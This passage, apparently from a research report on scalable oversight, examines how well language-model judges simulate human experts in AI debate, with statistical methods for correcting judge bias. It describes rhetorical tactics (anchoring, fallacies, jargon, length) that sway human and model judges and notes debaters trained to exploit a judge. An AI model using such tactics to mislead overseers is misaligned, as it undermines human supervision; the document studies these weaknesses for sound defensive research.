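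| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though the decline was just short of significant (p = 0.068). Carro and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't assume the benefits people get from debate extend to AI supervisors.

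However, the models started with far more knowledge than the people, and the last two columns suggest that this explains much of the difference. Four of the five models corrected wrong answers at about the same rate as people or higher, and abandoned right answers at a lower rate. They gained little overall because they had few wrong answers to correct. A judge that started at 41.3% and had GPT-5.2's two rates would finish at about 66%. Even with Claude Sonnet 4's rates, it would rise to about 47%.

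These rates are rough because each model had only between 14 and 30 wrong answers. Many of those were probably the same question in both orders, and the questions may be unusual. Some may be errors in the answer key, since Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and no domain expert checked them. For example, one general statement labeled true, that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, is debatable.

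Three small open models did worse, and their knowledge doesn't explain why. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts depended heavily on the order of the arguments. It was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second.

### Simulating someone who doesn't know

Carro and colleagues wanted model judges that started out wrong as often as people, so they prompted each model to hold either the true or the false general belief. Average accuracy before the debate then fell to between 50% and 54% for the commercial models. After the debate, GPT-4o reached 60.86% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.10%, both significant gains, while the other three hardly changed.

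Those two results are within about three points of the people's 57.61%, so both models look like good simulations on final accuracy alone. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 100% of the time when told the truth and 20% when told the falsehood, while people who believed the truth were right 70% of the time and those who believed the falsehood were right 44% of the time.

The models also corrected wrong answers less often than people did. Of the people with a false general belief who chose the wrong specific statement, 36% changed to the right one after the debate. Among models told to hold the false belief, the figure ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 26% for GPT-4o. The debate may have failed to persuade these models, or they may have stayed in their assigned role. The prompt instructed them to answer authentically from the assigned perspective and also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough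 reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model could interpret these instructions as contradictory.

People who know little about a subject are usually unsure. Before the debate, people rated their confidence at about 58 on average, whereas the prompted models averaged between 77 and 98. People's confidence after the debate was a useful sign of accuracy, since 75% of judgements made with confidence of 85 or more were right, compared with 61% of all judgements. In the model panels, judges told to hold a false belief were less confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. If the laboratory used this confidence to decide which plans to send to an expert, it would send the wrong ones.

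A better way to simulate ignorance is to ask about things the model can't know, such as the laboratory's unpublished results or events after the model's training ended. Carro and colleagues point to experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024), in which only the debaters could read the passage that contained the answer. Model judges in those experiments started near chance, and debate helped them. The 2026 results are therefore good evidence that these prompted models are poor substitutes for uninformed people, but weak evidence that model judges can't benefit from debate.

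Newer models have superseded all five commercial judges. OpenAI now has GPT-6 models, Google has Gemini 4, and Anthropic has Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. More knowledgeable models will probably start with accuracy even closer to 100% on questions like these, so choosing questions they can't already answer will matter more.

### Juries

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes, which the members had cast separately. Majority verdicts were right 43.06% of the time before the debate and 62.50% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave 45.83% and 65.28%. Both gains from before to after the debate are significant, but the weighted vote was right in only two more groups than the majority vote after the debate.

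In other sessions, two to four people discussed the debate in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy stayed almost the same (62.99% before and 62.20% after), while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Accuracy among people who discussed the debate with two language models rose from 54.29% to 57.14%, but the change wasn't significant.

The model juries mostly consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with prompted beliefs. In panels of three, debate raised the accuracy of majority votes from 50.51% to 53.79% and of weighted votes from 52.53% to 55.30%, neither significantly. Panels of seven gained no more. Requiring the three judges to agree reduced accuracy from 48.96% to 44.04%. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.26% to 64.29% in panels of seven that mixed models. Those judges also had different demographic personas, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of variety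 helped.

Discussion without a required consensus changed average accuracy by similar amounts among people (−0.8 points) and in panels of three Claude judges (−0.5 points), but the averages conceal a difference. People's accuracy barely changed, whether they had started with a true or a false general belief. Accuracy fell from 97.1% to 84.7% among Claude judges who had been told the truth and rose from 3.9% to 15.3% among those told the falsehood, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. Claude judges in the minority on their panel switched sides about three times as often as those in the majority (25.1% against 8.2%), whichever side was right.

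### Rhetoric

A simulated judge used to test debate formats also has to respond to rhetoric as people do. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate who committed the crime in four short detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches using one of four tactics: anchoring the reader on an early claim, fallacious reasoning, unnecessary jargon, or extra length. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit.

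The tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), and they could help either side. The estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The 30% of participants who correctly identified the manipulated side were less likely to choose it than the others were (48% against 63%).

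Liu and colleagues also published the verdicts of six language models on the same debates. These verdicts shifted by an average of about 25 points towards the manipulated side, three times the human figure. The models' shift is inflated because the researchers had used the same six models to choose the debates, keeping a rewritten version only if it moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it. The difference therefore doesn't show that the models are more easily swayed than people. The team had planned to compare people with models but left the comparison out of its analysis. A fair comparison would also need people to judge the rewritten debates that moved no model.

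People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. This may be an order bias, but that side spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two, so the first two stories may just have been easier. Running debates in both orders for each story would show which explanation is right.

### What people know, and what they look for

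People can also improve on a model's answers without being good at checking them. In an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.52 against 5.60), and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

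Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and defers on the rest to a model that is right 70% of the time. If the model does equally well on both groups of questions, the pair is right 30% + 0.7 × 70% = 79% of the time. That is 9 points better than the model alone, even though the person never caught an error by examining the model's reasoning. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy adds only 1.5 points. A simulated person can reproduce this gain only if it can answer questions that the other model can't, which is unlikely if both are copies of the same model.

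The longer version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with questions that few participants could answer unaided. The 192 participants questioned GPT-3.5, whose answers were right 75% of the time, and half first read arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%. The difference in overall improvement wasn't significant, but an exploratory analysis found that the arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong.

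This is one of the few results for people that researchers can compare with a similar one for model judges. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that hearing both sides also helped weak model judges when the model they were overseeing was wrong, but hurt them when it was right. Recchia and colleagues found no such harm for people. The studies used different tasks and formats, so this is only a hint that debate harms model judges in cases where it does not harm people.

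In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered questions on law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. They saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was right most of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so the list didn't help. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. Some took the lack of contradicting evidence as confirmation, and one wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

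Recchia and colleagues asked human judges for a probability before they saw the answer, after they saw it, and after they did their research. These records are therefore a stricter test of a simulated judge than final verdicts would be. The simulated judge would have to become more confident at the same stages as the human judges, including when its research should have made it doubtful.

### When debate helps a model judge

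*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives reasons why one model judge benefits from debate and another doesn't. In its experiments, a strong model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic (another copy of the same model) says whether it agrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The critic can take either side, whereas Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters a statement to defend. In the baseline, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

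The researchers score the judge by macro-F1, which is the average of its F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". The F1 score for a label combines how often the judge is right when it uses that label with the share of solutions deserving the label that receive it. Because both labels count equally, a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) |
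|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two pairings, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judges tended to summarise its objections without testing them. The researchers acknowledge that, with only five pairings, this explanation is a promising hypothesis. Most of the benefit came from the judges approving fewer wrong solutions. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

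Gemini 3 Flash gained 14 points in this study but didn't improve significantly in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. How a judge responds to debate therefore depends on the task and format as well as the model, so a laboratory can't measure it once and assume it holds everywhere. All the judges in this study were language models, so it can't show whether people respond the same way. But it suggests measuring how much better the critic is than the human judges, and whether they check the critic's claims.

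### Comparing effects

To validate a simulated judge for research on oversight methods, the laboratory should assign both people and simulated judges to the same conditions at random and compare how much each condition changes their verdicts. If τ_H is the accuracy of the people who see a debate minus the accuracy of those who don't, and τ_S is the same difference for the simulated judges, then the discrepancy is

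δ = τ_S − τ_H.

This calculation can be done roughly with the results from Carro and colleagues, using the change in accuracy from the first answer to the last. People's accuracy rose by 16.3 points with debate and fell by 2.5 with the adviser, so debate's advantage was 18.8 points. For Claude Sonnet 4 with prompted beliefs, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with debate and 3.5 with the adviser, an advantage of 2.0 for debate. The discrepancy of about −17 points is large but uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −35 to +2 if the judgements are treated as independent, and the human groups came from separate experiments with different pay and a different mix of beliefs.

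If each person judges one item and accuracy is near 50%, a better experiment needs about 400 people in each group to detect a 10-point discrepancy with 80% probability. Expert panels are rarely that large, so the laboratory would have each expert judge many plans, with a debate accompanying a random selection of them. No expert should see the same plan both with and without a debate. The laboratory can then measure how much a debate changes the acceptance rate for ordinary plans and the experts' accuracy on plans with deliberately hidden flaws.

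The simulated judges should receive exactly what the experts receive, including the same order of arguments and any chance to ask questions or search the web. The laboratory should choose the debates without consulting the simulated judge. It should also check that the judge's verdicts without a debate resemble the experts', because a judge that starts with many more right answers has less room to improve. Asking for a verdict before the debate lets the laboratory count corrections and abandoned answers, but people may stick to an opinion they have stated. The laboratory can measure this effect by asking only half of the experts and half of the simulated judges for a first verdict.

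Besides comparing average effects, the laboratory should calculate δ separately for judges who started out right and those who started out wrong, and check whether the debates that changed the experts' judgments most also changed the simulated judges' most. It should include some debates that use misleading rhetoric and some conditions that don't help people, such as a one-sided adviser, because a simulated judge that improves whenever it gets more text would make every method look good.

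If the laboratory tunes the judge's prompt to match the experts' response to debate, it should test the judge on another method, such as a single critique. Tests with ordinary debaters also can't show how the judge responds to a policy trained to exploit it. A safety case based on debate would need evidence about both kinds of debater.

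## Quantifying uncertainty and correcting bias with human labels

Suppose the laboratory wants to estimate what share of all 20,000 research plans its experts would accept. It runs the simulated judge on every plan, and the judge accepts 80%. If the laboratory treated each simulated verdict as a real expert's, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20,000) ≈ 0.003, and the laboratory would report that the experts would accept between 79.4% and 80.6% of the plans. But on the 400 plans that the experts also reviewed, the judge accepted 80% and the experts only 70%. The reported range is therefore almost certainly wrong, and running the judge on more plans would narrow it without correcting the error.

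*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) observes that evaluations using language models as judges typically report the raw figure without a confidence interval. To do better, the laboratory has to use its human verdicts to estimate the judge's bias and how uncertain that estimate is.

### Random variation and lack of knowledge

In *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, Roy and Oberkampf (2011) divide uncertainty, as NASA does, into random variation (aleatory) and lack of knowledge (epistemic). They add that the same quantity can be either, depending on the question. A factory's parts vary in length, so the length of a part chosen at random is random, but the length of one particular part is a fixed number that can be measured. Similarly, a randomly chosen expert's verdict on a disputed plan is random,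 while the verdict a particular expert gave last week is a fact the laboratory can look up.

A simulated judge has several sources of error:

| Source of error | Kind | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| The judge chooses its words partly at random | Random variation | Averaging several runs |
| Several prompts or models seem equally suitable | Lack of knowledge | Testing each one against human verdicts |
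| Experts disagree with each other | Random variation | Verdicts from more experts on each plan |
| An expert's verdict changes from day to day | Random variation | Repeated verdicts from the same expert |
| The experts have judged only 400 plans | Lack of knowledge | More human verdicts |
| The judge differs systematically from the experts | Lack of knowledge | Measuring the difference, then correcting or allowing for it |

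Reducing one of these errors usually does nothing for the others. Repeated runs, for instance, make the judge steadier but no less lenient.

Noise in human scores can also make a simulation look worse than it is. Roy and Oberkampf point out that random measurement error spreads out experimental results, so a model that doesn't include this error appears wrong. Similarly, a simulated judge that perfectly predicted each expert's settled opinion would give scores that vary less than the experts' scores on any one day.

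### The discrepancy term

Engineers often give the systematic difference its own term, following a model that the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan published in 2001. In its simplest form, it is

human(x) = simulated(x) + δ(x) + ε,

where x is a plan, δ(x) is the discrepancy and ε is random noise that averages to zero. Suppose the judge accepts a certain plan in 90% of runs and a randomly chosen expert would accept it with a probability of 60%. The discrepancy is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. Any single expert's verdict is either 1 or 0, so ε is either 0.4 or −0.6.

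The laboratory can't separate the two terms using one expert's verdict on one plan. If the expert rejects the plan, the judge may be too lenient about such plans, or the expert may be in an unusually strict mood. The laboratory can separate the terms by asking many experts about the same plan, or by averaging over many plans so that the noise cancels. The second method gives only an average discrepancy, which is −0.10 for the 400 plans. That could mean −0.10 for every kind of plan, or −0.02 for short plans and −0.18 for an equal number of long ones. For kinds of plan that no expert has judged, the data don't determine δ.

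### Unknown quantities as intervals

When engineers can't measure a quantity, Roy and Oberkampf treat it as an interval, without assuming that values in the middle, or anywhere else, are more likely. Their example is a simulation of a hypersonic wind tunnel, in which the air must not fall below 80 K because it could condense and damage the equipment under test. A single run gives 85.3 K, which looks safe.

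They then add the uncertainties one at a time. The temperature of the air supply varies randomly between runs, with a mean of 1,200 K and a standard deviation of 40 K, so they draw many values from this distribution. The effective radius of the test section is between 0.13 and 0.14 metres, depending on how air flows along the walls, which nobody has measured. They therefore repeat the whole calculation for ten radii across the interval and keep the outermost results. The true distribution of temperatures could lie anywhere between the two resulting curves.

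Next, they use the area metric to compare the simulation with test results (invented for the illustration) at lower pressures. They extrapolate the mismatch to the pressure of interest, which gives 3.27 K, and move both curves outwards by that amount. They add another 0.86 K for numerical error. They conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of falling below 80 K is between 0 and 25%. The operators would have to raise the supply temperature to be confident of avoiding condensation.

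The laboratory could treat its choice of prompt in the same way. If three reasonable wordings lead the judge to accept 77%, 80% and 84% of the plans, the laboratory has no grounds for preferring the average and should report a range of 77% to 84%. However, the experts accepted 70%, which is outside this range because the judge is too lenient with all three wordings. Varying the prompt shows how much the wording matters but can't expose errors that all the wordings share.

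Widening the middle figure by the area metric of 0.10 gives a range of 70% to 90%. The range includes the experts' figure only at its very edge, because the method widens it in both directions even though the judge erred in one. Such a cautious range suits predictions for conditions where nobody has measurements. If the laboratory chose its 400 plans at random from the 20,000, it can get a better estimate by subtracting the bias.

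### Prediction-powered estimation

The method for doing so is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It follows from averaging the discrepancy equation over all the plans. The noise nearly vanishes, so the average human verdict is the average simulated verdict plus the average discrepancy. The laboratory knows the first of these for all N = 20,000 plans and can estimate the second from a random sample of n = 400:

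estimate = (1/N) Σ s_i + (1/n) Σ (h_j − s_j).

Here s is a simulated verdict and h is a human one, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The first sum covers all the plans, and the second covers only those the experts judged. The estimate is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate. It has one part for each sum, so the standard error is approximately

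√(Var(h − s)/n + Var(s)/N).

In the 400-plan table, h − s is +1 for the 16 plans that only the experts accepted (4%), −1 for the 56 that only the judge accepted (14%), and 0 for the rest. The variance of h − s is 0.04 + 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.17, and the variance of the simulated verdicts is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The standard error is √(0.17/400 + 0.16/20,000) ≈ 0.021, and the 95% confidence interval is about 66% to 74%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the first term, so running the judge on a million more plans would hardly narrow the interval.

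Without the judge, the 400 expert verdicts would give the same estimate with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400) ≈ 0.023. The laboratory would need about 485 expert verdicts to reach 0.021 without the judge. The judge's 20,000 verdicts therefore reduce the standard error by the same amount as about 85 more expert verdicts would.

A weighted version does better:

estimate = (average h in the sample) + λ × (average s over all plans − average s in the sample).

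Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge, and λ = 1 gives the original method. The best weight depends on how well the simulated verdict predicts the human one. The experts accepted 82.5% of the plans that the judge accepted and 20% of those that it rejected, a difference of 62.5 percentage points, so the best λ is close to 0.625 (about 0.61 after accounting for the finite number of plans). The estimate is 0.70 whatever the weight, because the judge accepted 80% of plans both in the sample and overall. But the best λ reduces the standard error to 0.019. Matching that with human verdicts alone would take about 565 of them.

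Chen and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, no method can have a smaller variance than the weighted version unless it makes further assumptions. A judge that agrees with the experts on 82% of plans therefore adds the equivalent of at most about 165 labels to the laboratory's 400. The gain is large only when agreement is very high. If the judge agreed with the experts on 95% of the plans, and its errors were split evenly between the two kinds, the 400 labels would be equivalent to about 1,670.

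### Correcting for known error rates

An older method comes from medical screening, where researchers estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the experts would accept a share θ of the plans, the judge should accept

p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀),

where q₁ is the share of good plans it accepts and q₀ is the share of bad plans it rejects, with the experts deciding which are good. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

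θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The laboratory's judge has q₁ = 264/280 ≈ 0.943 and q₀ = 64/120 ≈ 0.533, so the estimate is 0.333/0.476 = 0.70, as before. But dividing by 0.476 more than doubles any error in the numerator, and q₀ comes from only 120 plans. Chen and colleagues prove that this method has a larger variance than prediction-powered inference in large samples. In the example, it is even worse than ignoring the judge:

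| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 expert verdicts alone | 0.70 | 0.023 | 400 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.70 | 0.036 | 165 |
| Prediction-powered | 0.70 | 0.021 | 485 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 0.70 | 0.019 | 565 |

If 70% of the plans are acceptable and the judge can read an unlimited number of them, the Rogan–Gladen method beats the human labels alone only when the judge is right more than about 87% of the time. This assumes the judge is equally accurate on good and bad plans.

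The method is attractive because the laboratory could measure q₀ and q₁ once and use them for other plan-writing models without collecting new labels. This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on every model's plans. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies what happens when the rates differ. Suppose a second model's plans are no better, so that the experts would again accept 70%, but its bad plans are more persuasive and the judge accepts 60% of them instead of 47%. The judge then accepts 84% of the plans overall, and the Rogan–Gladen formula with the old error rates gives an estimate of 78%. The correction therefore doubles the second model's false advantage, from four points in the raw verdicts to eight.

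Fiedler measures a judge's quality by J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0 for a judge that can't tell good from bad and 1 for a perfect one. Errors from reusing old rates grow in proportion to 1/J. When judging answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, one judge had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A stronger judge had values of 0.18 and 0.53. In one comparison in the case study, sharing error rates made the better model look worse, and the confidence interval excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. The confidence interval for that difference must include zero before the rates are shared, but this doesn't prove that sharing is safe. To check this condition, the laboratory needs expert verdicts on each model's plans, which brings back much of the labeling that sharing was meant to avoid.

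Other methods use the error rates to make a decision rather than an estimate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit α, while keeping the risk of wrongly certifying a bad model at, say, 5%. Suppose the laboratory will adopt the plan-writing model only if the experts would reject fewer than 35% of its plans. The judge rejects t = 53.3% of bad plans and f = 5.7% of good ones, so if the true rate were exactly 35%, it would reject

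a = f + (t − f)·α = 0.057 + 0.476 × 0.35 ≈ 22.4%.

The model passes if the judge's actual rejection rate is below

a − 1.645 × √(a(1 − a)/N + α²·t(1 − t)/n₁ + (1 − α)²·f(1 − f)/n₀),

where N = 19,600 is the number of plans that only the judge has read, and n₁ = 120 and n₀ = 280 are the numbers of bad and good plans behind the two error rates. If the laboratory knew the error rates exactly, the last two terms would disappear and the cut-off would be 21.9%. The judge rejects 20% of the plans, so the model would pass. With the uncertainty in the error rates included, the cut-off falls to 19.3% and the model fails. A standard test on the 400 expert verdicts alone would have passed it, since the experts rejected 30% and the cut-off for that test is 31.1%.

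Feng and colleagues derive the conditions under which their test is more powerful than one that uses human labels alone. They acknowledge that versions of prediction-powered inference have more power, but accept the lower power of their method because it shows which kind of error makes a judge unsuitable.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can help when there are few human labels. It estimates the failure rate and both error rates together, while keeping each error rate within a range that the human labels make likely. For the laboratory's judge, the share of bad plans rejected would have to be between about 48% and 58%. These limits make the estimate less variable, but they bias it if the true rate is outside the range. In the paper's tests, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared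 with other methods that treat all items alike. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence, with separate error rates for each group, reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when there were the fewest human labels.

### How many human labels to collect

Researchers often collect expert ratings, show that a model agrees with them, and then leave the ratings out of the main analysis. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, instead proposes a two-stage design in which the model rates every item, people rate a random subset, and the final estimate uses both sets of ratings. The estimate stays valid even if the model predicts human ratings badly, because the researchers know each item's chance of human review.

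Kim also shows how to choose the size of the subset in advance. Suppose a study without a model would need T human labels. If ρ is the correlation between the human ratings and the best prediction of them from the model's, rearranging Kim's variance equation gives the number of labels needed with a model that rates N items:

n = T(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²T/N).

For T = 200 and ρ² = 0.7, the study needs 65 human labels if the model rates 2,000 items, and 92 if it rates 400. As the number of model-rated items N grows, the number of human labels n approaches a floor of T(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here. The laboratory's judge has a ρ² of only about 0.30, so it could never save more than about 30% of the human labels, however many plans it rated. The formula needs an estimate of ρ² from a pilot study, and if the pilot overestimates ρ², the main study will collect too few human labels.

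Researchers can save more by collecting more human labels where the model is less informative. In one of Kim's examples, 1,000 items form two equal groups, with ρ² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The cheapest design with the precision of 200 human labels uses 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Taking 150 from the first and 45 from the second would give the same precision at twice the cost. The savings over sampling both groups at the same rate are modest, though. They reached 12.9% when the ρ² values were 0.8 and 0.1, and barely 2% when they were 0.6 and 0.3.

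Sometimes human answers are available only for questions similar to the one being studied. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use those similar questions to work out how much to trust the simulated answers. For each one, they calculate a confidence interval from the first k simulated answers, widen it by a fixed factor, and check whether it contains the human average. When k is small, the intervals are wide and nearly always contain it. As k grows, they narrow around the model's own average and miss the human average more often. The largest k that keeps misses acceptably rare, divided by a factor that accounts for the widening, is roughly the number of people the model is worth. The model behaves as if each answer came from a randomly chosen member of a hidden group of that size.

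Across 385 questions from American opinion surveys, GPT-4o's simulated answers were about as informative as answers from 58 people, the highest figure among the eight models tested. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models predicted how many pupils would answer correctly, no model was more informative than about 20 people. For a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, a sample of 58 people gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and a sample of 20 gives about 22. Generating thousands more simulated answers doesn't shrink these margins. None of the eight models was newer than GPT-5 mini, so current models may be more informative.

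The laboratory could use this method to predict the acceptance rate for a new batch of plans before any expert had read them. It would need expert verdicts on many earlier batches, and the new batch would have to resemble those. The guarantee holds only on average across batches, so the interval for an unusual batch may well be wrong.

### Heuristic validation and statistical calibration

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of justifying the use of simulated people in behavioural research. In heuristic validation, researchers show that a model resembles people in one setting and then let it replace them in a related one. In statistical calibration, they collect human answers in the setting they care about and use them to correct the simulated ones, as prediction-powered inference does. Most of the agreement tests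 for simulated judges are a form of heuristic validation.

According to Hullman and colleagues, researchers can replace people with a model without a correction only if the model's training text does not contain the scenarios in question and its errors are unrelated to whatever the researchers are comparing. High accuracy doesn't guarantee the second condition. They cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

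For example, suppose experts would accept 70% of the plans on each of two topics, and a judge is wrong about 10% of the plans on each. If all its errors on the first topic are wrong acceptances and all its errors on the second are wrong rejections, it will accept 80% of the plans on the first topic and 60% on the second. The judge is 90% accurate and its average acceptance rate across the two topics is right, but the laboratory would see a false difference of 20 percentage points between them. A separate random sample of expert verdicts on each topic would let the laboratory correct this.

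Calibration avoids such errors, but the gains so far have been small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have been. Another project, which used 100 human responses from each of two large surveys, gained up to 14%. Hullman and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to the models and partly to people's inconsistency, which makes their answers hard to predict. They also ask whether researchers who have collected enough human answers to measure the bias would be just as happy without the simulation. The laboratory might be just as happy with its 400 expert verdicts alone, because they have a margin of error of 4.5 percentage points and the best use of the judge reduces this only to 3.8.

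Heuristic validation is more defensible in exploratory work. A researcher could use simulated judges to choose the three most promising of twenty debate formats and then test those three on people. A poor choice would waste time but wouldn't lead to a false conclusion about people. Even so, false effects like those Ye and colleagues found can be common. In one large set of replications that Hullman and colleagues cite, models gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

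### What the corrections require

All of these corrections need human labels on items that the laboratory has sampled, at random or with known probabilities, from the population on which it will use the judge. If the experts picked the 400 plans because they looked interesting, the average discrepancy on those plans may not apply to the rest. Prediction-powered inference allows the judge to be biased, to run on any prompt, and even to have memorised some published verdicts, as long as the same holds equally for the sampled plans and the rest. The laboratory has to measure the discrepancy on verdicts that it didn't use to choose the prompt, such as a random subset of the 400 set aside for this.

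The corrections also apply only to averages. After the correction, the laboratory can expect the experts to accept about 14,000 of the 20,000 plans, whereas the judge accepts 16,000. The laboratory still doesn't know which of the judge's verdicts are wrong. Subtracting 0.10 from every score would correct the average but leave the plans in the same order.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

To correct individual verdicts, the laboratory has to send some plans to its experts, and the obvious ones to send are those the judge is least confident about. The benefit depends on how many plans the experts can read. The judge disagrees with the experts on 18% of plans, or about 3,500 of the 19,600 they haven't seen. Even if the experts read 400 more and the judge was wrong about all of them, correcting those verdicts would lower the error rate only to 16%. Sending uncertain cases to people therefore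 works best when they can review a substantial share of those cases, or when only a few decisions matter, such as which plans to fund.

Suppose the experts could review the 20% of plans on which the judge is least confident. If half of the judge's errors are among those plans, the error rate falls from 18% to 9%. If the judge's confidence is unrelated to its errors, the rate falls to about 14%, which is no better than reviewing plans at random. If only a twentieth of the errors are among those plans, because the judge is usually confident when it is wrong, the rate falls only to 17%.

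The usefulness of a confidence estimate also depends on how the laboratory obtains it. The laboratory can run the judge several times and treat disagreement between the runs as a sign of doubt. This detects plans on which the judge's verdict varies, but not those on which it makes the same mistake every time. Asking the judge for the probability that the experts would accept a plan could reveal more, if the judge can recognise the kinds of plan that divide them. But the judges that Carro and colleagues prompted to hold false beliefs were more confident when they were wrong, so the laboratory has to test stated probabilities against human verdicts before relying on them. The judge may be well calibrated on ordinary plans and badly overconfident about a rare kind, so good overall calibration isn't enough.

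The experts should therefore also review a random selection of the plans on which the judge is confident. These reviews are the only way to find its confident mistakes, and they let the laboratory keep estimating the overall acceptance rate. For that estimate, each reviewed plan must be weighted by the inverse of its chance of review, as in Kim's design. Suppose the judge is unsure about 2,000 plans and confident about 18,000, and the experts review 200 of each, chosen at random. Each review then represents 10 plans in the first group and 90 in the second. If the average discrepancy is −0.28 in the first group and −0.08 in the second, the weighted average is 0.1 × (−0.28) + 0.9 × (−0.08) = −0.10, and the estimated acceptance rate is 70%. If the laboratory counted all 400 reviews equally, it would get a discrepancy of −0.18 and an estimate of 62%.

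## Where a validated simulation can be trusted

Expert verdicts on a random sample of plans show how well the simulated judge does on the population the sample came from. The laboratory will soon want to use the judge on plans from outside that population, where the measured agreement of 82% may not hold. A new version of the plan-writing model may produce longer plans, the research may move to another subject, or the plans may become too difficult for the experts to assess. Engineers handle the same problem by recording the conditions in which a simulation has matched reality and comparing them with the conditions in which they intend to use it.

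### Domains of validation and operation

In NASA's terms, a validation point is a set of inputs at which a simulation compares favourably with its referent. The domain of validation is the region enclosing all these points. The domain of operation is the region in which the real system has operated or is meant to operate. A simulation's limits, which are wider still, are the outermost bounds within which it produces results. NASA calls it extrapolation when engineers use a simulation outside its domain of validation but inside its limits.

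A simulated judge will return "accept" or "reject" for almost any input, including a plan in a field its training didn't cover or a cake recipe. A normal-looking verdict is therefore no sign that the input resembles anything in the validation tests.

NASA's levels of validation evidence depend on how similar the referent (what the simulation is compared against) is to the real system, how much of the domain of operation the validation points cover, and how many of the simulation's outputs match the referent.

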